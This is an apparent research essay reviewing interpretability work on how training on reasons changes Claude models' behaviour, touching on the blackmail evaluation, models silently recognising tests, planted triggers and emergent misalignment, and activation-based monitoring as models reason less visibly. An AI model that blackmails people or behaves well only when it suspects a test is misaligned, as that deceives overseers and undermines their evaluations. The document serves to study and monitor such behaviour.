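*Teaching Claude Why* contains no internal measurements. Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare activations before and after training, look for features, or intervene on anything inside the model. They infer from the model's behaviour that documents improve its "pretraining prior". Li and colleagues likewise rely on the models' choices and written reasoning.

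Several internal changes could produce the same results. Training on reasons might strengthen a principled character that the model already represented, add knowledge about Claude that the model uses in dilemmas, or make the model better at detecting that a dilemma is a test. If the first explanation is right, activations during the blackmail test should move towards the assistant end of the axis that Lu and colleagues measured, and reversing that shift should make the model blackmail again. The two cheese models would suit this experiment especially well because they had identical SFT. Any consistent difference between their activations must therefore come from the documents, either directly or through how the documents changed the effect of SFT.

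Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in open models before and after fine-tuning. The models had learned planted triggers, emergent misalignment, or traits hidden in seemingly unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had from pretraining. None of this training was meant to teach principles, so the result may not apply to training that is.

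Anthropic has tools that could address the question in Claude. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the rebuilt activation worse, so training favours informative descriptions. But training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, and they could contain invented details, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

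Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used these descriptions to find cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. For the blackmail experiments, Anthropic chose models whose pretraining ended before it published the scenario. Those models couldn't have read about the scenario, but they could still have noticed that it was artificial. A low rate of blackmail might then be partly due to the models behaving better because they suspected a test.

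A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It measures how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation, then averages the results over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions corrupts the average. Their version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It detected intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

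Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic now puts more effort into such tools. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, but has shifted towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. One cause of the shift is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasons a model gives may reveal less about how it reached a decision. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.
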